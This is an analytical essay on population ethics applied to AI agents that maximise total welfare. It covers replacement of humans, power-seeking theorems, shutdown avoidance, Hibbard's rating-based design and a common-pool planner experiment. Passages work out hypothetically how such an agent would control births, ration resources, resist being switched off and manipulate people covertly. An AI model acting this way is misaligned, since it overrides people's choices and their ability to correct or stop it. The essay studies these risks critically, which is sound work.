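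The essay argues that utilitarians in AI companies are a danger to humanity, and that the 0.01% compromise shows whom they would choose if they could not have both. The share calculation supports the essay's account of what the total view implies. The essay is much weaker as evidence about particular people, since it relies heavily on their connections with the effective altruism movement and concedes that possibly none of them endorse extinction. In the forum discussion *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, one participant says that most people in the movement, including those who call themselves utilitarians, hold no such views.

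AI Frontiers recommends "Eigenism", a theory that weights each person's concern for others by how closely they are connected, so it would usually favour humans over distant machines. One critic in the forum discussion objects that the same weighting could favour people of one's own sex or race. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* objects to a different part of the theory, which divides a fixed amount of concern among identical copies of a person. Under this rule, if enough copies of John are already suffering, creating vastly more suffering copies would hardly matter.

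On the total view, whether replacement would be a disaster depends largely on what the replacements feel. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* contrasts the wish to fill the cosmos with happy beings with "human species preservationism", the view that the survival of the human species matters most. Someone with the first aim has no direct reason to object to a takeover by AI systems that don't share human preferences, if those systems are conscious and create many happy minds. According to the post, efforts to make AI share our preferences would clearly serve that aim if they made future minds more likely to be conscious, but people should prove this effect rather than assume it.

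The usual objection to negative utilitarianism, the view that we should minimise suffering, is that its followers would have to destroy the world if they could. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that traditional utilitarianism has a similar problem. It implies that it would be right to kill everyone and replace them with beings whose total welfare was even slightly greater. Knutsson argues that people who reject the negative version because of world destruction need to explain why replacement is any less serious, though he doesn't claim that this refutes traditional utilitarianism. A traditional utilitarian can answer that a world full of happy beings is better than an empty one, but existing people are killed in either case.

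Others reject replacement because they want humanity to continue, and don't think they need to justify this by adding up welfare. *Why I am not a successionist* accepts very gradual change, provided that each generation comes from the one before and endorses it. It contrasts this with a case in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas eventually become intelligent and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet.

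One could give the agent a version of this wish by adding a fixed amount V to the score of every future in which humans survive. The agent would then leave humans H units whenever V exceeded H(k − 1). In the last row of the table, V would only have to exceed 999,000, about one millionth of the largest total.

But the people who want humanity to continue usually also want it to keep governing itself. The agent could collect the whole bonus by keeping a few humans in a reserve that it ran, which AI Frontiers calls a "terrarium", so the score would have to value human self-government separately.

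## Would it control people in order to raise the total?

A sum of welfare counts only how people fare, so the agent is indifferent between a plan people chose and a plan it forced on them if they would be equally well off under both. It would therefore control people whenever control raised the total. It could limit or increase the number of children they have, take resources, stop anyone from interfering with its plans, or change the people themselves.

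### Births and consumption

In the resource model with R = 1,000 and c₀ = 1, total welfare is highest with a population of 368. Suppose each generation has its own 1,000 units, and people left to themselves would keep the population at some other size. A newcomer lowers the others' total welfare by about 1, so one more birth changes the total by the newcomer's own welfare minus 1.

| Population | Welfare each | Total welfare | Effect of one more birth on the total |
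|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.61 | 322 | +0.61 |
| 368 | 1.00 | 368 | 0 |
| 600 | 0.51 | 307 | −0.49 |
| 900 | 0.11 | 95 | −0.89 |

At 600 people, the agent would limit births, and reducing the population to 368 would add 61 to the total. It would make an exception for parents who gained more than 0.49 from having the child. At 200 people, it would press for more children. It would leave a reluctant couple alone only if an unwanted child lowered the total welfare of people already alive by more than 0.61, not counting what they lose by sharing resources.

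We can't tell from the agent's goal alone which of these policies to expect. If the zero level were 0.5 instead of 1, the best population would be 736, and the agent would want more births at 600 people too.

The formula also doesn't treat preventing a birth differently from ending a life. At 600 people, an early death removes that person's utility of 0.51 from then on but leaves the others with resources worth about 1. The formula would count grief and fear against killing, but not the fact that the person already exists.

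The agent would also ration consumption. Suppose one of the 368 people takes 10 units instead of 2.72. Her own welfare rises by 1.3, but the others lose 2.7 between them, so the agent would stop her unless doing so lowered total utility by more than 1.4. The agent would have to enforce saving too. With η = 1.5 and no discounting, its plan requires people to save two thirds of output, which few would do voluntarily. A later generation could also spend everything that earlier ones had saved for the generations after it, so the agent would need to control every generation's spending to carry out its plan.

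### Resources, and people who might interfere

Many writers on AI expect almost any capable agent to seek power, because resources and freedom from interference help with nearly every goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of this claim. They consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states, receives a reward in each, and follows the best possible policy for its rewards. A state gives the agent more power if an agent starting there could do better on average across many different goals:

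**power of a state = ((1 − β)/β) × average over reward functions [ best discounted total from that state − reward in the state itself ]**

The subtraction leaves out the current reward, which the agent can no longer influence, and the factor in front turns the rest into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. After a permanent shutdown, the agent stays in one state forever, so its power is the average reward there, 1/2. In a room with two states, where it can move freely and stay in either, it can pick the better one, so its power is the average reward of the better state, 2/3. With n such states, its power is n/(n + 1).

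The theorem compares two actions, such as entering a large room and entering a small one, when neither room leads to the other. If the large room contains a copy of everything in the small room, swapping rewards between matching states turns any rewards that favour the small room into rewards that favour the large one. So among all the ways to rearrange a given set of rewards, at least as many favour the large room as the small one. In this sense, most reward functions favour keeping options open.

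This result holds at every discount factor, but it requires an exact match between the two sets of options, including their timing. The conditions are easier to meet at β = 1, when the agent maximises its average reward over an endless future. Rewards along the way don't affect that average, so only the states where the agent ends up matter. If it could settle in any of ten states, one of which is shutdown, random rewards would make shutdown the best in only one case in ten. An agent with β = 0 looks just one step ahead, and random rewards give it no more reason to enter a large room than a small one.

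Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising average reward tend to avoid shutdown. They only conjecture that, when β is close to 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. They say nobody yet understands formally when seeking power in their sense disempowers anyone else, and they describe an environment where gaining power is a detour for most goals. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the theory beyond optimal policies to any decision-making that depends on the expected utility of outcomes.

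In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about a particular agent from such theorems. He gives the example of a man who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but this doesn't mean he could easily have turned out that way. Training may likewise make some goals much more likely than the goals we get by swapping their values around.

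Thorstad also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it can only do harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. One could object that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike, but this would mean that the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent would do, which also undermines the argument about shutdown.

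Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the idea that power is useful for most goals. The earlier theorems assume that an agent maximises a discounted sum of separate rewards, as the additive agent does. Tarsney wants a result that covers any utility function over final outcomes. He finds that one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The idea is more useful for prediction when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because an agent that can bring about any outcome can bring about the one it likes best.

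We can work out the additive agent's attitude to shutdown from what it values. Suppose people would keep the population at 600 without the agent, while the agent would bring it to 368. Switching the agent off loses 61 units of welfare in every generation, or a total of 61/(1 − β) over an endless future. That is about 120 if β is 0.5 per generation, and about 6,100 if β is 0.99. The more weight the agent gives to later generations, the more harm it would accept now to stay in charge.

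But the agent's own survival doesn't count toward the sum. If people would manage better without it, or wanted to replace it with a better planner, it would help them switch it off. As Thorstad points out, an agent can seek power in the theorem's sense and still selflessly want to benefit humanity.

He adds that finding something useful is different from being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The additive agent shares only his concern for welfare. It would rob the bank if the money would do more good elsewhere, after allowing for the customers' distress and the effect on public trust in banks.

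### Changing the people who are counted

Changing people may take fewer resources than changing their circumstances. If the agent could halve everyone's zero level, so that people needed only half as much for a life worth living, each of the 368 people would gain 0.69 in welfare without receiving any more resources. If welfare is satisfaction, the agent could also raise it by making people satisfied with whatever they have.

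Hibbard tries to design an agent with no motive to do this. His agent uses people's ratings of possible futures in place of a direct measure of their welfare. A first system observes people and learns a model of each of them, without acting in the world except to report what it has learned. A second system then does the acting. For every future it considers, it asks the model of each person on a list D to rate that future between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, its score is the average:

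**U(future) = (1/|D|) × Σ over people d in D [ d's rating of the future ]**

Here |D| is the number of people on the list. Since that number is fixed, the future with the highest average rating also has the highest sum of ratings. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 1 gives everyone the same maximum influence, rather like one person, one vote. Hibbard concedes, however, that there is no rigorous basis for adding up different people's ratings.

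If the ratings came from people living in each future, the agent could raise its score by altering those people. Hibbard gives the example of an AI that operates on a human's brain so that he will reward it whether or not it helps him. Hibbard's own 2001 proposal, to train AI on human expressions of happiness, had the same flaw. His solution is to use the values people have now, by having a model of each present person explore a simulation of the future and then rate it. If people today would hate to undergo such surgery, the agent gains nothing from how pleased they would be afterwards.

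This removes the most direct motive for altering people, but it makes the agent depend on what they notice. The simulation covers only a short period at the end of each possible history. The agent picks the future with the highest rating, so it will favour futures that look good on a brief visit, and harm that people miss doesn't lower the rating. Hibbard accepts that seeing a future is less accurate than living in it, but expects people as a whole to recognise a catastrophe.

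Present values also go out of date. Hibbard asks whether we would want our world run according to the prejudices of past centuries, and he has the agent relearn people's values periodically. But an agent maximising the present ratings then has a reason to prevent people from changing their minds, because their new values will determine what it does later. It might also remove the updates from its own program. Hibbard proposes a more complicated design, in which the agent models itself, to avoid this second danger. Even if that works, an agent that rates futures by today's values may still favour futures in which people keep those values.

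The list D contains the people alive when the agent begins to act. Because the list is fixed, the agent can't raise the average by creating vast numbers of people who give every future a 1. Newcomers' ratings don't count, but newcomers still use resources. If 200 people share 1,000 units and another 168 arrive, the welfare of each of the original 200 falls from 1.61 to 1. An agent that considered only the interests of those 200, as some ethical views recommend, would therefore have a motive to prevent births. In Hibbard's design, newcomers depend on the goodwill of people already on the list, who may want children or care about future generations.

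The list also has to change eventually. Hibbard suggests that the people on it could decide by consensus who counts as human, so that new kinds of being could join. Each addition would reduce the existing members' influence, so they would have some reason to refuse.

People on the list may also die. Suppose three people rate a future at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, for an average of 0.6. If the agent dropped the dead from the list, killing the third person would raise the average to 0.85. Hibbard therefore keeps the dead on the list with a rating of 0, so killing the third person would lower the average to 0.57. Since 0 is the lowest possible rating, a person's death can't raise the average by changing their own rating.

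The agent can still raise the sum through other people's ratings. If the third person's death let the other two rate the future at 0.96 and 0.88, the sum would rise from 1.80 to 1.84, and the agent would prefer that she die. The lower a person's rating, the less the sum loses when that person dies. The agent also has a reason to keep people alive against their wishes, because even a rating of 0.01 adds more to the sum than a death.

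One could protect the worst off by scoring each future by its lowest rating, an approach associated with John Rawls. Hibbard rejects this because the agent would help only the least contented person, which he considers politically unrealistic, and because one inconsolable person could make every future score the same. A single unavoidable death would also fix the lowest rating at 0, but leaving the dead out would reward the agent for killing whoever was least satisfied.

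He settles on a concave average. This applies a curve with diminishing returns, such as a square root, to each rating before averaging, so raising a low rating counts for more than raising a high one.

To test how well this protects a minority, suppose everyone rates the present arrangement at 0.64, and a new policy would reduce one person's rating to 0.04 and raise the others' ratings to 0.81. Under the plain average, the agent adopts the policy if at least four people benefit, and with the square root, if at least seven do. The lowest-rating rule would never allow it. The square root therefore means that more people must benefit before the agent will mistreat someone, but in a large population there will often be enough. Hibbard acknowledges the danger of a tyranny of the majority, noting that the Nazis came to power in a democracy and that slavery persisted in the United States under a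 democratic constitution.

He also admits that his design is "collectivist and intrusive", which goes against his own somewhat libertarian instincts. The agent must know everyone well enough to predict how they would rate any conceivable future. He considers two ways to let people opt out. Someone could refuse a personal AI companion but still let the agent observe and model her. Her ratings would then count but might be less accurate. If she refused to let the agent model her at all, her ratings would not count. The agent would still have power over her, and she would depend on other people's compassion.

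Hibbard accepts the intrusion because he fears that separate AI systems serving different owners would compete in ways that endanger everyone else. But he admits that a single system would have absolute power over humanity, and that the temptation to abuse that power would be great.

### A planner in charge of a shared pool

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) tested a much simpler planner on real people in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*. The planner controls a pool of 200 units shared by four players and decides how much each player receives in each round. Players keep some of what they get and return the rest, which grows by 40% and goes back into the pool. The pool can hold at most 200 units, and once it is empty, the players get nothing more.

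If everyone keeps 29% of what they receive, the pool lasts indefinitely and the four players can take about 57 units a round between them. If one player keeps more, that player gains and the others lose.

The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate people who had played the game, then used reinforcement learning to train the planner on these simulated players. The planner's goal was to maximise the sum of what all four players kept over 40 rounds, with no discounting. This utility is additive, although it adds up money instead of welfare.

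The first main experiment had 160 groups of human players, with 40 under the learned planner and 40 under each of three simple rules. The equal rule gave everyone the same share of the pool. The proportional rule gave larger shares to players who had returned more in the previous round, and the mixed rule was halfway between the two. In the table, the Gini coefficient measures how unequal the players' total earnings were, with 0 meaning everyone earned the same.

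| Rule | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Players still taking part at the end of those games | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | All four | About 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | All four | About 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | Never all four | Just under 0.4 |
| Learned planner | 65% | All four in more than half | Just over 0.2 |

Players under the learned planner earned about 150% more in total than those under the proportional rule, which was the most profitable of the simple rules. The equal and mixed rules had low inequality mainly because everyone earned so little.

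The planner controlled players by withholding resources. When someone returned too little, it typically gave that player nothing for one to five rounds, then made a generous offer to encourage cooperation. It was harsher when the pool was low and shared more equally when the pool was full. The learned planner was more lenient than the proportional rule, which permanently excluded any player who returned nothing even once. Nothing in the planner's goal rewarded leniency or equality, but players who came back could help refill the pool and so raise the sum.

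The planner couldn't force players to return anything, change what they wanted or bring in new players, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have used such powers. Its leniency also depended on players being useful. A planner with the same goal would probably do best to give nothing to someone who never returned anything, at least until the last few rounds.

Koster and colleagues also wrote a simple rule that imitates the planner. It mixes equal and proportional shares, with a weight of (pool/200)²² on equal shares. The weight is about 0.1 when the pool holds 180 units and 0.3 at 190, so the rule is almost entirely proportional until the pool is nearly full. The researchers compared this rule with a retrained planner in 160 new groups. Players earned more in total under the planner, but they judged the simple rule fairer and easier to understand, and would rather play under it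 again.

Part of this preference may come from the instructions. Players under the simple rule learned how it worked, but those under the planner learned only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. All the players were from Britain or the United States and played for modest sums. Even so, the result shows that people may prefer a manager that earns them less.

### How much harm would deter it?

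The planner in the experiment had a goal that counted only money, so whether players liked it made no difference to that goal. An agent that adds up welfare would also count resentment, fear and the frustration of having no say. But it would leave people alone only if these harms were larger than the gain from controlling them.

Suppose control lowers each person's welfare by x in every generation. Without control, there are 600 people and the total is 307. With control, there are 368 people with a welfare of 1 − x each. Control raises the total as long as x is below about 0.17, so the agent would leave people alone only if control took at least a sixth of their welfare. If the uncontrolled population were 200, the limit on x would be about 0.13, and if it were 900, about 0.74. At 300 people the limit is less than 0.02 because the total is already close to its maximum, so even mild resentment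 of being controlled would deter the agent.

The agent will tolerate much more harm if it falls on a single generation. Suppose it controls births among 600 people now, and this raises the total welfare of each of the next ten generations by about 61. Without discounting, the total gain is about 614, so the agent would impose the controls even if each of the 600 people lost up to 1.02. That is twice each person's entire welfare of 0.51, so their lives would no longer be worth living. With a discount factor of β = 0.5 per generation, the agent would impose the controls only if each person lost no more than about 0.10.

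Much of the harm also depends on people knowing what the agent is doing. If they resent open control, the agent has a reason to influence them in ways they won't notice. Hibbard expects that his own design would manipulate people subtly if they gave overt manipulation a low rating.

One could define a person's welfare to depend directly on whether she runs her own life, so that controlling her would count as a harm even if she never found out. A large enough weight on independence would then rule out most of the policies described above. But an agent that adds up welfare would still control one person to stop her from controlling two others.

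## How do other ways of combining welfare change the result?

What the agent demands of people depends on how it combines their welfare. So far it has used the total view, which adds up everyone's welfare. This is only one aggregation rule, or way of turning the welfare of many people into one score for a future.

The table gives the resource model's solution under seven rules, with the zero level at 1 unit as before. In the formulas, w is one person's welfare. For a given number of people, equal shares are best under all seven rules, so each person has a welfare of ln(R/N).

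| Aggregation rule | Score of a future | Best population, R = 1,000 | Welfare each | Best population, R = 1,000,000 | Welfare each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | sum of w | 368 | 1.00 | 367,879 | 1.00 |
| Critical level of 1 | sum of (w − 1) | 135 | 2.00 | 135,335 | 2.00 |
| Priority to the worse off | sum of √w | 607 | 0.50 | 606,531 | 0.50 |
| Rank discounting | sum of 0.99ʳ × w, where r is a person's rank, counting from the worst off | 129 | 2.05 | 330 | 8.02 |
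| Average times log of population | ln N × average w | 32 | 3.44 | 1,000 | 6.91 |
| Average view | average w | 1 | 6.91 | 1 | 13.82 |
| Maximin | lowest w | 1 | 6.91 | 1 | 13.82 |

The average view and maximin, which looks only at the worst-off person, always want the fewest people allowed, which here means one.

The total view, the critical-level rule and the priority rule are all additive. If someone with c units has a score of g(c), the future has a score of N × g(c). Since N = R/c,

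**score of a future = R × g(c)/c**

The best share c is the one that maximizes g(c)/c, which doesn't depend on the total stock R. A stock a thousand times larger therefore supports a thousand times as many people at the same standard of living.

Additive rules are also separable, which means that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) point out in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* that, given a few other plausible conditions, a fully separable rule has to be additive.

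Rank discounting isn't additive, because a person's weight depends on how many others are worse off. The weights never add up to more than 99 for any population. The weights of 330 people add up to 96% of that maximum, so the agent uses nearly all of a larger stock to make people richer. Under the logarithmic rule, each doubling of the population adds the same amount to the multiplier, so the best population keeps growing, but only as the square root of the stock.

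### Raising the bar for a new life

A critical level is the welfare a new person must exceed for their existence to make the future better, if their existence affects nobody else. On the total view, this level is zero. Under a critical level of α, the score is the sum of (w − α) over all people, where w is each person's welfare.

In the resource model, a critical level of 1 has the same effect on population size as raising the zero level from 1 unit to 2.72, because ln(c) − 1 = ln(c/2.72). The best share is again e times the zero level, or 7.39 units. At 200 people, the total view favours more births, but with this critical level each birth lowers the score by 0.39, so the agent would try to prevent it.

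Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, defend critical levels above zero. In one of their examples, adapted from Parfit, a single parent has a disabled child whose lifetime welfare will be 0 without extra resources. If the parent spends those resources on the child, the parent's welfare is 6 and the child's is 5. If the parent instead has a second child and spends the resources on that child, the parent has 6, the first child 0 and the second child 6. The total view favours having the second child, by 12 to 11, which many people find wrong. At a critical level of 1 the options tie, and at 2 helping the first child is better, by 7 to 6.

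Other rules also favour helping the first child, so the case for critical levels rests more on separability. Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert imagine a group who leave Earth, settle on a distant planet and lose all contact. If nothing the settlers do can affect anyone on Earth, it seems odd that they should need to know how many people live there, or how well, to decide what is best for their colony. A critical-level rule lets the settlers ignore Earth. In *Intertemporal Population Ethics* (1995), the three economists had already derived such rules from a weaker condition, that the welfare of the dead should make no difference to present choices. Their framework also ruled out discounting later welfare.

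The drawback of a positive critical level is that it counts some good lives as losses. This leads to what the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called the Sadistic Conclusion, that it can be better to add people whose lives are not worth living than to add people whose lives are. With a critical level of 1, adding one person with a welfare of −1 lowers the score by 2, whereas adding five people with a welfare of 0.5 lowers it by 2.5.

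*Escaping the repugnant conclusion* (Asheim and Zuber, 2014) discusses a worse version, the Very Sadistic Conclusion, which compares whole populations. For any population of terrible lives, some population of good lives is ranked below it. A thousand people with a welfare of −10 each have a total score of −11,000, while 23,000 people with a welfare of 0.5 each have a total score of −11,500, so the agent would choose the thousand terrible lives.

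The problem also appears in the resource model. Under the total view, the best population is 368 people, each with a welfare of exactly 1. With a critical level of 1, that population scores 0, the same as an empty world. A population of 600 people, each with a welfare of 0.51, scores −293, so the agent would prefer that none of them existed.

A low critical level reduces this problem, but makes the rule favor huge populations with low welfare again. Whatever the critical level, the rule prefers a large enough population just above it to ten billion excellent lives. Asheim and Zuber call this the Weak Repugnant Conclusion, and how bad it is depends on how good a life at the critical level is. Blackorby and colleagues describe rules that avoid both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusion, but because those rules are not separable, Blackorby and colleagues prefer to accept the Sadistic Conclusion.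 No rule can meet every condition of this kind.

### Why priority to the worse off means more people

Prioritarians think a gain matters more the worse off the person who receives it. In the resource model, they want 607 people with half as much welfare as under the total view, though one might expect them to want fewer people who are better off.

If everyone in a population has welfare w, a newcomer still lowers the others' total welfare by about 1. The priority rule multiplies each person's small loss by 1/(2√w), the slope of the square-root curve at w, and counts the newcomer's life as √w. The newcomer's life therefore counts for about 2w times as much as the others' loss, compared with w times on the total view. The agent stops adding people when w falls to about 1/2, rather than 1 as on the total view.

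This happens because a new life starts from zero, and the first bit of welfare in any life gets the most weight. The people who give up resources already have that first bit, so the welfare they lose gets less weight. The same is true of any curve that has diminishing returns and gives a neutral life a score of zero. With the fourth root instead of the square root, the agent would choose 779 people, each with a welfare of 0.25.

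At 600 people, the priority rule still slightly favours another birth, while the total view would have the agent limit births. The priority rule also makes the Repugnant Conclusion easier to reach. With square roots, just over a trillion people with a welfare of 0.01 outweigh ten billion with a welfare of 100, whereas the total view requires a hundred trillion.

A prioritarian could reply by dropping the assumption that a neutral life scores zero, but that amounts to adding a critical level, which has the drawbacks already described. The square root also covers only lives worth living, so a complete version of the rule needs a curve that continues below zero.

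### Leaving numbers out

Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, thinks philosophers dismiss averages too quickly. If we know only that a population's total welfare is very large, its members may be flourishing, or there may just be a great many of them with lives barely worth living. But if the average is high, many of them must be doing well. He concedes that almost nobody accepts the average view.

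A familiar objection to the average view is that it recommends killing anyone whose welfare is below average, since this raises the average of those who remain. That follows only if the agent averages over the people alive at a given time. Grill, like Blackorby and colleagues, uses the welfare of whole lives instead. An early death then usually lowers the average, because the person who dies still counts and their life has gone worse. An agent whose utility function averaged only over the people alive at a given time would be dangerous in a way that no defender of the average view intends.

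Using whole lives doesn't remove the other problems. The average view still leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. In an example from Tarsney and colleagues, ten people have a welfare of 10. Adding one person with a welfare of −1 gives an average of 9, while adding two people with a welfare of 1 gives an average of 8.5, so it is better to add the one bad life than the two good ones. If the existing lives are bad enough, adding a bad life is even better than adding no one. In an example from Blackorby and colleagues, two people have a welfare of 6 and −14, which gives an average of −4, and adding a third person with a welfare of −2 raises that average.

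The average view isn't separable either. Suppose we add Euclid, who died long ago, to the example of the parent. If his welfare was 4, helping the first child gives a higher average than having a second child (5 rather than 4). If his welfare was −10, having a second child gives the higher average (1/2 rather than 1/3). Philosophers call this the Egyptology objection, because the value of having a child today could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

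Counting people who lived in the past can greatly change how many people an agent chooses to have. Suppose a hundred people lived before the agent started, each with a welfare of 2. An agent that averages over everyone who ever lives would then choose to have 35 people share its 1,000 units, instead of one. If it learned that those hundred people each had a welfare of 0, it would choose 116.

Maximin, the lowest-rating rule mentioned earlier and associated with Rawls, favors small populations even more strongly. Asheim and Zuber consider a version that breaks ties by comparing the next-worst-off people. This version ranks a single person above any population, however large and happy, if that person is even slightly better off than the population's worst-off member. They think this disqualifies the rule.

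Multiplying the average by the logarithm of the population is a compromise between the average and total views. It belongs to a family that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed in the 1980s, in which more people make a good future better, but each addition counts for less. Adding a bad life can still raise the score. For example, if a thousand people each have a welfare of −10, adding someone at −8 raises it. Asheim and Zuber prove that any rule in this family under which adding a bad life never raises the score must lead to either the Repugnant Conclusion or the Very Sadistic Conclusion.

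### Discounting by rank instead of by date

Asheim and Zuber's own rule keeps the shape of a discount factor but applies it to people's positions instead of their dates. It lines up everyone who ever lives from the worst off to the best off, and gives each person slightly less weight than the one before:

**score = Σ over ranks r [ βʳ × (u(w) − u(α)) ]**

β is now the weight of one rank relative to the rank below it, α is a critical level, and u is a curve, such as the square root, that can give extra priority to the worse off. The table uses β = 0.99, α = 0 and no curve.

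If each generation is better off than the last, this rule has the same effect as discounting by date, because later people rank higher. But if climate change makes a later generation poorer than ours, its members rank below us and their welfare counts for more than ours, because the rule discounts people by rank rather than by birth date.

The rule also limits the sacrifices that were troubling in an endless future. Suppose there is one person in each generation and everyone is equally well off. The first person can give up some welfare so that every later person gains a little. An agent following the undiscounted total view would accept any sacrifice, as in Arrow's example. An agent following maximin would accept none, because the first person would become the worst off. Under the rule with β = 0.99, the sacrifice is worthwhile if it is less than 99 times each later person's gain.

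Because the weights have a finite sum, no number of lives barely worth living can outweigh a large enough population of excellent lives, and no number of good lives can be worse than a population of terrible ones. The rule therefore avoids the Repugnant and Very Sadistic Conclusions. It also never counts adding a bad life as an improvement.

Even with α = 0, the rule can still count adding a good life as a loss. Suppose we add someone to the 129 people in the table who uses none of their resources. If the newcomer is worse off than they are, all 129 move up one rank and lose 1% of their weight. The score then falls unless the newcomer's welfare is at least 1.49. Asheim and Zuber acknowledge that their rule violates the principle that merely adding a good life never makes things worse. The rule also isn't fully separable, and Grill notes that a general form of the Egyptology objection applies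 to it.

I think the size of β creates a more serious difficulty. At β = 0.99, the worst-off 460 people have at least 99% of the total weight, however large the population, so in a world of eight billion the agent would give almost no weight to anyone else. If each generation had a thousand people instead of one, a sacrifice by the first generation would be worthwhile only if each later person gained more than 23,000 times what each of the thousand lost. More generally, Asheim and Zuber prove that for any fixed β, if all the groups in two populations are multiplied by a large enough number, the rule ranks the populations almost exactly as maximin with tie-breaking does.

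Choosing a β extremely close to 1 avoids this, but the agent then behaves almost like an additive one until the population is enormous. *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics* (Asheim and Zuber, 2018) describes the choice as one between two tyrannies, one in which a single worst-off person decides everything and another in which an unlimited number of better-off people override everyone else. Rank discounting lies between the two, and β determines how close it comes to either.

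### Adding over times but not over people

Grill's own proposal is to take the average lifetime welfare of everyone born in a given period, such as a year, and add up these averages over all periods:

**score = Σ over periods t [ average lifetime welfare of people born in t ]**

This view treats the loss of a long and happy future as a disaster, as the total view does, but like the average view it gives no weight to how many people are alive at once. Grill defends it only for future people. He thinks it plausible that a gift to someone born in 2207 is worth half as much if that year's population is twice what we expected, but he doesn't think the same about people who already exist.

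In the resource model, if each generation has one person, the sum of averages over T generations is T × ln(R/T), which is the total view's formula with generations in place of people. At R = 1,000, the agent would choose 368 generations of one person each. If each generation must have at least ten people, it would choose about 37 generations of ten. The total view gives 368 people the same score whether they live at once or one after another, but the sum of averages is higher when they are spread over more and smaller generations.

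The ancient Egyptians no longer affect the value of a child born today, because they lived in a different period. Tarsney and colleagues reply that this avoids only the most literal form of the objection. A woman in ancient Mesoamerica would still have had to consider the Egyptians of her own day, whom she could neither reach nor know about. Observers moving at different speeds also disagree about which distant events happen at the same time, so the score of a civilisation spread across space could depend on which observer's clock the agent used.

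Their decisive objection is that the rule can prefer a future that is worse for everyone. Suppose two people with welfare 21 and 31 are born in the first period, and one person with welfare 11 in the second. The averages are 26 and 11, which add up to 37. Now suppose the person at 21 is born in the second period instead, and everyone's welfare is 1 lower. The first period then has one person at 30, and the second has two people at 20 and 10, with an average of 15. The sum rises to 45, although the same three people exist and each is worse off.

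This problem seems to me as serious as Tarsney and colleagues say, and an agent that can influence when people have children could cause it. The total and average views never rank a future higher when it is worse for the same people. The problem comes from dividing people into groups whose membership the agent can change.

### What the choice of rule does to climate policy

Economists already use a discounted sum of average welfare, more for convenience than because they think it is right. *Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy* (Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues, 2017) compares it with a discounted sum of total welfare in DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate. Both rules add up each period's average welfare, discounted at 1.5% a year, but the total rule first multiplies that average by the number of people alive.

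They ran the model with the United Nations' high and low population projections and calculated the best carbon price, which equals the harm done by one more ton of carbon dioxide. Under the total rule, the best price is 85% higher with the high projection than with the low one in 2025, and 120% higher in 2050. Under the average rule, the difference in 2025 is only 5%.

More people produce more emissions under any rule, but the extra emissions take decades to matter. Under the total rule, a larger projected population justifies stricter climate policy immediately, because climate damage will hurt more people. Population growth increases the weight this rule gives to later generations, as a lower discount rate would. Scovronick and colleagues find that moving from the low population projection to the high one changes policy about as much as cutting the discount rate from 1.5% to 0.1%, and the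 choice of discount rate is one of the most disputed in climate economics. A larger population also lowers the best peak temperature, especially under the total rule.

The two rules differ even more in how they rank the populations. The table shows each projection's score under its best climate policy, as a percentage of the medium projection's score.

| Rule | High population | Medium population | Low population |
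|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum of averages | 99.5% | 100% | 100.6% |
| Discounted total | 192.3% | 100% | 40.4% |

If warming is limited to 2 °C or 3 °C, moving from the medium to the low population projection would soon save tens of billions of dollars a year in the cost of cutting emissions under the total rule. The smaller population is still far worse under that rule. Under the average rule it is slightly better, but the near-term savings are almost zero. Scovronick and colleagues point out that many writers recommend slower population growth as a climate policy, while the standard models use a total rule, under which slower growth would usually count as worse.

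The percentages for the total rule depend on the income below which the model counts a life as lowering the score. DICE sets this at $3,775 a year per person. Scovronick and colleagues try other levels in an appendix. With the level at zero, the high population scores 134% and the low one 78%. At $10,000, all three projections have negative scores because people in the coming decades are poorer than that, but the largest population is still the least bad. The high and low projections tie only at $43,915, roughly the United Kingdom's income per person at the time. Anyone who wants a critical-level rule to favor a smaller population in this model must therefore hold that a new life makes the world worse unless the person has a higher income than that.

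None of these levels affects the best carbon price. The model takes the size of the population as given, so a critical level subtracts the same amount from the score of every policy. An agent's choice of carbon price would therefore not reveal its critical level, but its choices about births would, if it could influence them.

### Counting only people who will exist anyway

Under all the rules so far, how good a future is doesn't depend on whom it is good for. On person-affecting views, a future can be better only if it is better for someone. Blackorby and colleagues reject these views but accept one premise behind them, that nobody gains by coming into existence, because someone who never exists doesn't go without anything. The philosopher Jan Narveson concluded that we should want to make people happy but be neutral about creating happy people.

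The simplest version of this gives the agent the following score:

**score = sum of the welfare of everyone who will exist whatever the agent does**

In the resource model, such an agent keeps the whole stock for the people already alive, however large the stock is. It has no reason to replace them with digital minds, however efficient those are. But it also has no reason to make sure that anyone comes after them.

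Parfit's best-known objection is a case in *Reasons and Persons* in which a community can either conserve its resources or deplete them. If it depletes them, people will be slightly better off for a couple of centuries and then much worse off for a long time. The choice also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after enough time, no one alive under one policy would have existed under the other.

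Suppose a hundred people are alive now, another hundred will follow them, and there are 1,000 units for both generations. The second generation consists of different people under each policy.

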